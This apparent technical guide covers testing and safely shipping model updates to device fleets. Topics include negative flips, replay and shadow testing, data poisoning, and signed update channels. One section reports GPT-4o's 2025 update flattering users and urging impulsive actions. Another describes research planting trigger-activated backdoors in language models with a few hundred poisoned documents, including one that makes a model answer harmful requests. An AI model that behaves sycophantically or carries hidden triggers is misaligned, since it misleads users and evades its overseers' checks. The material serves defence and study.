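Before training, the developer should hold out whole places or device types for testing, instead of random recordings from all of them, because test data that closely resembles the training data can inflate a model's score. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard driving benchmark were within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained new versions of three sensor-based driving models on data that kept the training and test areas apart, then compared the old and new versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The new versions scored 3.4 to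 6.1 points lower out of 100.

For one of the models, the gap was 6.9 points where the old version had trained on a drive past the same spot, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Much of the old version's apparent skill therefore came from memorizing particular places. Leaving Pittsburgh out of training lowered two of the models' scores by about 11 points there and by less than one point in the other cities. An earlier study found no such drop on partly re-rendered scenes, so the size of the effect may depend on the type of test.

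The developer can then train on the fleet's data alone and add one source at a time. It also helps to start from the full mixture and remove one source at a time, because sources can overlap. Two simulators might each improve the model when added without the other, yet either one might be removed from the full mixture without making the model worse.

Each comparison of datasets needs a control dataset of the same size and several training runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, trained robot models on recordings of people's hands and tested them on 20 simulated tasks. The average success rate was 50.0% with all 40,000 recordings, 54.3% with 5,000 selected for their relevance to the tasks, and 53.7% with 5,000 chosen largely at random. The 0.6-point difference between the two smaller sets was the average of three runs, with differences of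 +1.3, −5.2 and +5.8 points, and its 95% interval ran from about −13 to +14 points. With so few runs, even the gain over the full 40,000 could have been chance.

To decide how much to take from each source, Dimlioglu and colleagues ran small trials and fitted a curve for each city:

gain from n clips = a(1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most that the city's data can add to the score and τ sets how quickly the gain runs out. Their method always takes the next clip from the city where it should add most. For example, let city A have a = 4 and τ = 500, and city B have a = 8 and τ = 3,000. The first clip from A adds 0.0080 points and the first from B adds 0.0027, so the method takes about 550 clips from A before it takes any from B.

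On real data, the method selected clips from Boston and Singapore first, then mostly from Pittsburgh, and from Las Vegas last. It needed over 80% fewer clips than random selection to reach the same score. But Dimlioglu and colleagues used the standard test scenes from the benchmark that Poh and colleagues criticised, so some of the gains may come from memorising places. The curves are also based on the assumption that each city's data helps independently of data from the other cities.

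The developer should look at the worst slice of the test results as well as the average, but small slices are noisy. If there are 20 slices of 100 cases each, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them, the worst slice will typically show an error rate of about 16% by chance. A developer who finds a bad slice should therefore check it on fresh data before changing the mixture.

Looking at how the model fails also helps. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) separates failures where the robot never gets near the object from those where it misses by a few centimetres. If a new data source reduces only the first kind, it has probably improved the robot's recognition more than the precision of its movements.

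A source that raises the average but harms an important slice may still be useful in a smaller amount or at an earlier stage of training. Black and colleagues used their laboratory data in the first stage and left it out of the second, when they specialised the model for work in homes. If the harm remains at every amount and stage the developer tries, the developer should leave the source out when training the model for those devices.

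## Testing the new model against the one it replaces

A candidate can score higher on average than the current model and still fail on cases that the current model handles well. Suppose the current model is right 90% of the time and the candidate 92%. Running both on the same test cases might give:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 87% | 3% |
| Current model wrong | 5% | 5% |

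Negative flips are cases that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. Suppose a fleet makes 200 million decisions a day and 3% of them are negative flips. If the update removes 10 million daily errors, it also adds 6 million new ones. The total falls by 4 million, but the people affected by the new errors get a worse product than before.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as

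NFR = (cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases newly right minus the NFR, or 5 − 3 = 2 points in this example. You can't work out either share from the change in accuracy alone. A rise from 90% to 92% could come with no negative flips or with up to 8%. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) makes the same point about software that detects malicious apps, where new errors can have disproportionate consequences.

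Published flip rates aren't always comparable because some papers divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 3/90, or 3.3%, in this example. An accurate candidate also makes fewer errors that could be flips, so Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Here the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%, so the relative rate is 3/7.2, or 42%.

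### Where the new mistakes come from

Retraining causes flips even when nothing else changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random weights from which training started. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, but the two differed on 10.4% of the photographs. If half of those differences were cases where only the old copy was right, and half where only the new one was, replacing the old copy would give an NFR of 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

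*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, found similar instability in language models. Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a sentence-completion test from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. Updates that raised accuracy only slightly tended to cause the most such reversals.

Flips also happen on easy questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open language models. In one case, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its more accurate successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. They checked whether the old model had been less confident about the answers that later flipped. In the five updates between comparable models, they compared flipped answers with unflipped ones on a set of multiple-choice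 questions, and the old model had been less confident about the flipped answer 74% to 84% of the time. On a set of programming problems the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. A developer who retested only the cases where the old model had low confidence would therefore miss many flips.

Returning to an old model is also an update and can cause flips too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge search results. In one test, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

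### Weighing flips by severity and by slice

The NFR counts every new mistake equally, so a developer has to weight flips by harm, as with collisions and needless stops. Suppose the 10 million corrected errors in the first example were all needless scam warnings. Suppose also that 6,000 of the 6 million new errors are missed scams, each as harmful as 1,000 needless warnings, and the rest are needless warnings. The new errors then do as much harm as about 12 million needless warnings, which outweighs the 10 million corrected.

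Because summaries and other free text have no single right answer, Echterhoff and colleagues scored the old and new outputs against a reference text, then recorded how many outputs got worse and by how much on average. After the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of dialogue summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. The average loss can be small even when a few outputs are terrible, so someone should read the worst ones.

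A developer also has to check results for individual slices, such as one language or type of phone. If one language supplies 5% of decisions and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while accuracy elsewhere rises to 93.2%, overall accuracy is still 92%. Each slice needs enough test cases to reveal regressions. With 100 cases and a true NFR of 3%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no negative flips.

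Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. With 1,000 cases and the percentages in the first example, the standard error of the 2-point gain is about 0.9 points. It would be 1.3 points if each model were tested on a different set of 1,000 cases.

Severe flips may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. If a developer finds none in 10,000 representative cases, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but that could still mean 60,000 severe errors a day in this fleet. Developers therefore need separate test sets in which dangerous cases are much more common than in everyday use.

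### Training a candidate to keep what worked

One way to reduce flips is distillation, with the old model as the teacher. Ordinary distillation also teaches the candidate the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed "focal distillation", which gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. The candidate minimises

ordinary training loss + Σ (α + βcᵢ)Dᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right about example i and 0 otherwise. Dᵢ is half the squared distance between the two models' raw scores for that example. With α = 1 and β = 5, an example that the old model got right has six times the weight of one it got wrong. On ImageNet, focal distillation changed the results as follows:

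| Update | NFR without it | NFR with it | New model's error rate without it | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | 6.4% | 2.4% | 30.3% | 30.5% |
| Larger network | 4.9% | 2.9% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| Larger network and more data | 3.6% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 27.9% |

In the last row, for every 100 cases, the method prevented about one negative flip but added about four errors overall. The old model in that test was wrong about 35% of the time, so imitating it probably held the candidate back. The weights also need careful tuning, since raising β to 20 in the first test produced more flips than using no distillation.

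Averaging many networks reduces flips without this loss of accuracy, because the quirks of individual networks partly cancel. When the old and new models were each an ensemble of 16 networks, the NFR was 1.7%. But an ensemble that size has 16 times as many weights to store and run, and the method requires the old model to have been an ensemble too. *ELODI* (2022) trains a single network to imitate an ensemble, to try to get the same low flip rate.

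MUSCLE adapts distillation to language models with LoRA add-ons, called adapters. The developer first trains an ordinary adapter for the new base model, then uses it as the starting point for a "compatibility adapter". When the compatibility adapter predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly, training moves it towards the new model's probabilities; otherwise, training moves it towards the old model's. The device needs only the finished adapter and the new base model.

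On the sentence-completion test, MUSCLE cut the NFR of the Llama update by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%, and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Part of that reduction came from the higher accuracy, and the relative rate fell by only about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. MUSCLE did little when the old model was much weaker. In one update tested on school mathematics problems, where the old model got only 3.4% right, MUSCLE cut flips by 2% and lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

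Later work deals with updates that add categories, such as when a photo app learns to recognise more animals. The new categories crowd the old ones, so a slight shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training. The network has to separate the old categories more clearly to overcome the bonus, and it keeps that wider margin when the developer removes the bonus. The network also learns from both the old model and an independently trained new one.

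On ImageNet, this reduced the NFR from 9.2% to 6.1%, while the overall error rate barely changed (32.9% to 32.8%). But the error rate on the original categories fell by 3.7 points, so the error rate on the new categories must have been higher than with ordinary training. A developer who adds categories because users need them may not want to trade accuracy on those categories for improvements on the old ones.

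Three other approaches change the update in different ways:

- **A hard limit.** *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that minimises error while keeping the NFR at or below a set figure. In practice they relax the limit into a distillation term, so the developer still has to check the result.
- **Mixing weights.** *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a method by Schumann and colleagues that interpolates between the old and new models' weights. This needs two models with the same structure.
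- **Keeping both models.** Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests that looked most likely to flip back to the old model. Of three cases they highlight, only one had a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points. They also chose the warning signal for each case after seeing the results.

Keeping both models is hard on a phone that barely has room for one. All of these methods also depend on the old answers being worth keeping. After concept drift they may not be, so the developer should relabel old examples before training a candidate to preserve the old answers.

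### Apps and add-ons built on the old model

Other companies' software may depend on details of the old model that the model's developer never tested. Apple lets app developers send prompts to the language model built into its devices. That model changed with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. Apple told developers to test their prompts each time and, for iOS 26.4, to keep separate prompts for each version if necessary. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises running prompts on both the old and new models and checking for unexpected differences. An app has to support both models until all its users have updated.

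Adapters are less portable than prompts. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit, and each adapter takes up about 160 MB. The last toolkit version doesn't work with iOS 27 or later. In a forum thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a reply apparently from Apple staff confirms that Apple stopped supporting adapters as of iOS 27. An app that relied on an adapter needs a different design.

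Different Android phones run different versions of Gemini Nano. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* explains how an app can look up the version, but Chrome hides it from web pages. Google has promised that code written for its open model Gemma 4 will work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4 (9to5Google, 2026). It has also committed to keeping the results of its ready-made functions consistent as the model improves (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

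An app's code can keep working after a model update even though the model's output has changed. Android Authority found one version, Nano 4 Fast, more accurate than Nano 3 but much wordier. An app that displays answers in a small box could switch to the new model without any error but cut off half of every answer.

An old adapter can load on a new base model and still work badly. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained personal adapters for 19 people to predict which of 15 tags each person would give a film. They then replaced the base model with a refreshed version that had the same structure but different weights. The old adapters loaded normally, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) found that the effect on an old adapter depends on what the base model learned in the update.

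When the structure changes, the old adapter won't load at all. A developer can't retrain a personal adapter centrally without the user's private data, and the phone may have deleted the user's past choices. Heirloom avoids the need for them. The phone runs the old personal model on stored film descriptions and records the probability it gives each tag. It then unloads that model and trains a new adapter to reproduce the probabilities. After an upgrade from one generation of a Qwen model to the next, the results were:

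| Adapter on the new model | Accuracy | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adapter, with no personal training | 46.7% | 38% |
| Heirloom | 59.5% | 15% |
| Retrained on the user's own tags | 61.2% | 15% |

Heirloom kept the average at about its old level of 58.9%, but roughly 9% of all predictions still changed from right to wrong. On one phone, the transfer took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. The experiment involved only 19 people and a simple task, so it shows that the method is feasible but doesn't establish how well it would work across a fleet.

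### Fixed test sets and replay

In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about a cloud-served assistant at Microsoft, Burns (2025) pointed out that a new model rarely passes or fails a test outright, as an ordinary program often does, because some responses get better and others worse. Developers therefore use a series of tests, starting with those that can't affect anyone.

Developers should start with a fixed test set because it is quick to run and lets them compare every version on the same cases. The set should include past failures. For example, Waymo's cars moved off too early beside school buses, so the company has good reason to test every later version on stopped buses. A fixed set becomes less useful as engineers choose models that do well on it, so developers also need fresh cases that nobody has used for tuning.

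Next, the developer can replay recordings from the fleet through both models. These recordings include unusual combinations of weather, noise and behaviour that test writers leave out. A flip can occur only where the two outputs differ, so people need to label only those cases to count every flip. In the first example, that is between 8% and 13% of cases, depending on how often the models are both wrong but give different outputs.

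Replay works well for separate decisions, such as naming the animal in a photograph. It is much less reliable for a car, whose next camera image depends on what it has just done. If xₜ is the situation at time t and aₜ the action, the next situation follows the distribution

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ).

In a recording, the model that was driving at the time chose every action aₜ. The candidate may choose a different action, but the recording still shows what happened after the original one.

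On a road, a candidate that steers half a degree too far to the right at 15 metres per second would drift about 0.13 metres per second and leave a typical lane within six seconds. In replay, each new image shows the recorded car back in the middle of the lane, so the test shows a steady half-degree difference from the recorded steering but no lane departure. Replay also keeps other people's behaviour as it was recorded. If a cyclist moved aside after the old model slowed down, the cyclist will still move aside in replay, even if the candidate would have kept its speed.

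### Simulation and shadow mode

In a simulator, the candidate's actions change what happens next, so the half-degree error would take the simulated car out of its lane. Engineers can also repeat dangerous situations without risk. But how simulated people behave depends on their designers or training data. If the simulated cyclists always give way, a candidate that cuts too close to them will pass the test. Engineers can vary the cyclists' behaviour and check whether the candidate still passes, though they may not think of what a real cyclist would do.

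In shadow mode, the new model runs on a device's live inputs while the current model stays in control. This tests the new model under current conditions on the device's own hardware, and can reveal that it runs too slowly or overheats the device. Shadow mode also uses extra memory and power, and many phones can't hold two large language models at once.

Wactorz, software for small devices by Kasnesis and colleagues, runs the active version of a model and a "shadow" version on the same inputs. Operators label some of the results, and the software compares the versions on measures such as false alarms per day and time to detection. A policy sets how much better the shadow version has to be, how many days the trial must last and how many labelled inputs it needs. If the shadow version meets these conditions, the software can promote it to active automatically or after an operator confirms. Kasnesis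 and colleagues demonstrate the system but don't measure how often it promotes a bad model.

Shadow mode has the same limitation as replay, because the current model's actions still determine which inputs the candidate receives next. Running a scam detector in shadow mode shows which pages it would flag, but not whether users would heed the warnings or how scammers would rewrite their pages in response.

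### Expert use and small user trials

People who use a candidate for hours can notice things that nobody has written a test for. They are best at finding changes that affect many responses, such as a different tone. A tester who has 200 conversations will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000, so a large test set is better for finding rare faults.

A small user trial is usually the first test that shows how the public reacts to the candidate. In an A/B test, the developer gives the candidate to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the current model. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the result still depends on what the developer measures and for how long. A trial small enough to be safe is usually too small to reveal rare harms.

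### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran most of these tests on an update to GPT-4o, the cloud-served model then behind ChatGPT, but still had to withdraw the update within days of releasing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about their mental health.

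OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

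Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.30 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. One change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.18, and two leave it ahead by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's fixed tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results and launched the update.

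The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings would distort the training and then make the result look like a success. Harm from months of bad personal advice would also be hard to see in immediate ratings. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

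The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither of its accounts includes the size of the A/B test or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

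OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- Some updates would have an additional "alpha" trial with users who had volunteered to give feedback.
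- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

A sycophancy test should make sycophancy easier to catch, but it won't catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Letting testers' doubts block a launch protects against a broader range of faults, but OpenAI didn't explain how strong those doubts have to be. Suppose 1 update in 20 is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is harmful rises from 5% to about 17%. A 17% chance of harm to hundreds of millions of people easily justifies delaying the launch to find out what the testers noticed and write a test for it, though abandoning every such update would waste many good ones.

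## Protecting training data and the update channel

The tests described so far are meant to catch accidental faults, but an attacker can also change a fleet's behaviour. One method is data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data to change the trained model. Another is to alter or replace the files that devices install. These threats need separate defences. Signature checks don't stop a poisoned model, because the developer signs it like any other, and controlling the training data doesn't stop an attacker from sending devices a different model.

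### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72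 models.

The poisoned documents gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the models wrote gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

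Many updates fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. The team also tested this case, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples that taught it to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Spot checks would rarely find so few documents. If a reviewer read 10,000 of the roughly 155 million documents in the largest model's training data, the chance of seeing any of the 250 would be about 1.6%.

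The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The backdoors were simple, and the team didn't test whether they would survive realistic safety training. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails. The experiments involved only language models, so a driving model might need far more poisoned examples or far fewer. But the experiments show that a developer can't count on extra clean data to dilute an attack.

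### What the 2026 studies add

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, in which posts in public discussions make a model favour one of two named entities. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. About 40% of that effect remained after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. Later training can therefore remove much of this kind of bias, although the models were small and the results cover only three pairs of entities. Using a hundredth as much poison reduced the effect on the smallest base model to about a sixth, from 18.6 points to 3.0.

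*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much poison damages a model's performance on ordinary text. It fits the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, with

Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage only to a tenth. Both C and a changed during training, and at a standard training length both were higher for larger models. General damage therefore depends on the share of poisoned data, while the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. A developer has to watch both.

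### Limiting and tracing contributions

When an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, limiting how many each user can supply helps. If an attacker needs 250 examples, a single device could send them all, but a limit of five per device would force the attacker to use 50 devices. Fake accounts are cheap, so the limit should apply to something that costs money to copy, such as a physical device with an identity key built into its hardware.

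Differential privacy also limits how much one person can poison a model, but the limit weakens quickly when people work together. Ignoring the small δ term, k contributors can multiply the probability of a given result by up to e^(kε), where ε is now the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one contributor, 2.7 for ten, and about 22,000 for 100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

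Developers should also record each example's origin, including the device or supplier, the date, the software version and who labelled it. If a labelling contractor turns out to have been compromised, the developer can find every model that used the contractor's work, remove the bad records and retrain. A digital fingerprint of each dataset, stored after review and checked before training, also helps to show whether a web page or a supplier's file has changed in between.

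Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. A developer who deletes recordings to protect privacy, or uses federated learning, loses much of this advantage because they can inspect less of the data.

### Robust averaging and rare users

In ordinary federated learning, the server averages the model changes that devices send. Suppose four devices would change a parameter by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and a fifth, controlled by an attacker, sends 50. The average is about 10.1, so one device has decided the result. There are several ways to prevent this:

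- **Clipping** shrinks any change u that is larger than a limit C, replacing it with u × min(1, C/‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is its size. With C = 0.2, the average becomes 0.124.
- A **trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Dropping one from each end gives 0.11.
- The **median** takes the middle value, which is also 0.11.

The median fails once attackers control more than half the devices in a round. Attackers can also send changes that stay within the normal range and push the model slightly in the same direction every time.

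Secure aggregation makes these defences harder to use, because the server sees only the sum of the devices' changes and can't calculate a median from it. Devices can clip their own changes, but an attacker's device may skip this step unless it has to prove that it clipped them. A server that decrypts contributions inside a trusted execution environment, as Google's newer system does, could in principle check individual contributions without showing them to anyone.

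Filters like these can also discard updates from honest users. Suppose 95 of 100 devices would raise a parameter by 0.1, and the other five, whose owners speak a minority dialect, would lower it by 0.4. The average change is 0.075, but the median and a trimmed mean that drops 5% from each end are both 0.1, so the five devices have no effect on either. Five attackers working together could send exactly the same numbers as these five users.

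Unfairness rose 16% when Zanella and colleagues left out the cheapest phones. This gives some idea of how excluding phones to stop an attack could affect fairness, although their test wasn't about stopping an attack.

The developer could instead take a median within each dialect group, so that the five devices are no longer outliers. But six attacking devices that joined that group could then outvote its five honest ones, whereas attackers would need 101 devices to outvote all 100 honest ones. For small groups, it is probably better to hold unusual contributions for review than to delete them automatically, and to collect some data from volunteers whose identity the developer has checked.

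### Clean test sets and hidden triggers

A clean test set contains only cases that trusted staff have collected and labelled, and few people can change it. Without one, an attacker can poison the training and test data in the same way. If the attacker labels a certain kind of scam page as safe in both, the poisoned model will score well on those pages by calling them safe.

A clean test set is good at revealing general damage but poor at revealing backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, even on phrases that resembled it, and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks. A test set that doesn't contain the trigger can't detect such a backdoor, however many cases it has.

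The developer can search for triggers directly, or train a second model without a suspect data source and look for inputs on which the two models disagree sharply. Neither method is certain to find a trigger that is a rare phrase or an unusual image. The developer therefore still needs limits on contributions and records of the data's origin, even when a candidate model passes every test.

### How a device checks an update

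A model may pass through several servers and networks on its way to a device, and an attacker who controls any of them could replace the file. To detect this, the device runs the file it received through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, and compares the result with the hash the developer published. Changing a single weight in the model gives a completely different hash.

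An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too, so the developer signs the hash with a private key. Each device leaves the factory with the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them.

If there is only one private key, whoever steals it can install anything on the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, reduces this risk by giving separate keys to four roles. TUF's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the storage and expiry times below.

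| Role | What it signs | Key storage | Expiry | What a thief with only this role's keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for every role | Offline | 1 year | Replace all the other keys and install anything |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Offline | 1 year | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Can be online | 1 day | Nothing without the timestamp key |
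| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot file | Online | 1 day | Hide new updates until the snapshot file expires |

A device checks an update in this order:

1. It starts from the root file it already trusts and downloads each newer one in turn. Both the old and the new root keys must have signed each file, so a device that has been switched off for years can still follow every change of keys.
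2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It checks the snapshot file against the timestamp file, and the targets file against the snapshot file. These checks stop an attacker from combining files that the developer never released together.
4. It downloads the model, stopping if the file exceeds the listed size, and compares the hash. Only then does the installer get the file.

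Expiry dates protect against a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps showing a device old files so that it appears up to date. When the timestamp file expires after a day, the device can detect the problem, but it can't get the update while the attacker blocks the connection. The device also needs a trustworthy clock, since setting the time back would make expired files valid again.

A role can also require signatures from a minimum number of keys, called a threshold. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, suggests requiring at least five signatures if eight administrators hold root keys. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of five or more being stolen would be about 6 in a billion. In practice the risk is higher, because one burglary or one flaw in the signing software could expose several keys. The threshold also lets the developer keep working after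 losing up to three keys.

Automatic publishing weakens this protection. Python's *Secure PyPI downloads with signed repository metadata* is a plan to use TUF for PyPI, the public library of Python packages. To publish new packages immediately, the plan keeps a key for signing file hashes on an online server, along with the snapshot and timestamp keys. An attacker who takes over that server can sign malicious packages until PyPI's staff use the offline root keys to revoke the stolen ones. A fleet developer who releases a few models a month can avoid this risk by keeping the targets keys offline.

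### Two repositories for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, and the carmaker has to decide which software each of them gets. Uptane divides this work between two servers. The Image repository holds all the approved files, and people sign the files' details with keys kept mostly offline. The automated Director repository looks up which software each vehicle has and signs a list of what to install next.

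The vehicle's main update computer accepts a file only if both repositories have signed matching details. A thief with only the Director's online keys therefore can't introduce new software, but can still select the wrong approved files, for example versions that don't work together. To limit this, both repositories should list the type of hardware that can run each file, so that each computer refuses files meant for other hardware. Computers too weak to run every check may verify only the Director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest.

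Uptane's designers assume that an attacker may take over either repository, but not both. According to its deployment guide, a theft of the Image repository's keys is much more serious than a theft of the other repository's keys, and could let attackers tamper with files undetected. The carmaker should then replace the keys, restore the files from an offline backup and update every vehicle by hand, perhaps at a dealership. An over-the-air fix isn't reliable because the attacker may already control the computer that would receive it.

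### Matching an update to the right devices

Phones and sensors differ so much that a genuine update for one can break another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, publishes the SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) specifications. They describe a manifest, a signed file that tells a device what an update contains and how to install it. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, sets out the manifest's contents, which include a hash, a sequence number, and identifiers for the vendor and class of device.

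A class can be as narrow as one hardware revision with one version of the software that runs the model. A developer with a 4-billion-parameter model for powerful phones and a 2-billion-parameter model for others could give each group of phones its own class, so that a phone would reject the wrong model before downloading it. A manifest can also specify what must already be on the device. For a LoRA add-on, it could list the hash of the only base model that the add-on works with.

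*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifest's format. The device first checks the signature, then whether the update applies to it. It then downloads the files, installs them and verifies the result. If the power fails partway through, the device must be able to resume or start again safely. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved an earlier draft as a Proposed Standard.

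Because the author signs the manifest before it leaves the developer, someone who takes over a download server can block updates but can't forge them. If someone steals the author's key and a device trusts that key alone, the thief can install their own updates to anything the key has permission to change. SUIT manifests can carry signatures from several parties, so a manufacturer can require more than one. They can also carry signatures made with different algorithms, which would help a fleet move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

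These designs protect the route from the release server to the device. A model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, can protect the earlier route from the training system to the release server. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The tool can sign with an ordinary key, but anyone who steals that key can sign models in the developer's name until users stop trusting it. The tool can instead use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login, issues a certificate lasting only minutes and records the signature in a public log. A key stolen the next day is useless, but someone who takes over the login can still sign. The tool doesn't give a device a way to check which version is newest, so a fleet also needs a system such as TUF.

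### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. A poisoned model passes every check described above, and so does a faulty update that the developer releases by mistake. Uptane explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package from the threats it covers. In *Secure PyPI downloads with package signing*, a forum discussion of Python's plan, one participant objected that signing would neither prevent nor identify malicious packages published through the normal route.

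Developers can give the test team its own signing key. Uptane allows a carmaker to require signatures from several roles on the same file, so devices could refuse any model that the test team hasn't signed. A signed model may still have faults that the tests missed. The team should sign the exact file that devices will install. If engineers compress the model after testing, its hash changes and the compressed version needs its own tests.

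### Refusing old models and restoring them

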